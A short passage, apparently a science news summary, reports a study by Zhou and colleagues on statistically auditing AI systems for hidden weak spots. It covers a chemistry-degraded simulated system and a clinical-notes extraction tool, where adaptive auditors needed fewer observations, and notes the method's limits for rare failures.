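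The researchers degraded a simulated system's answers to chemistry questions and had different auditors look for the weakness. An auditor that already knew to test chemistry needed 15 to 25 observations to prove the weakness existed. The researchers also audited a program that extracts social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. With a target of 83%, an auditor that learned from each result concentrated on the weak categories and needed fewer observations than auditors with fixed sampling plans.

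Those fixed-plan auditors also passed many of the systems with a planted weakness. Each pass was statistically correct, because it meant only that the auditor's strategy had not found a failing group. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass would show that the whole system is robust if the budget were large enough and the auditor were certain to find any weakness eventually, but they warn against claiming this when the auditor is weak. The failures in their experiments were also common, in groups that made up at least 5% of inputs, so the results do not show how well the method would work for an attack that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.
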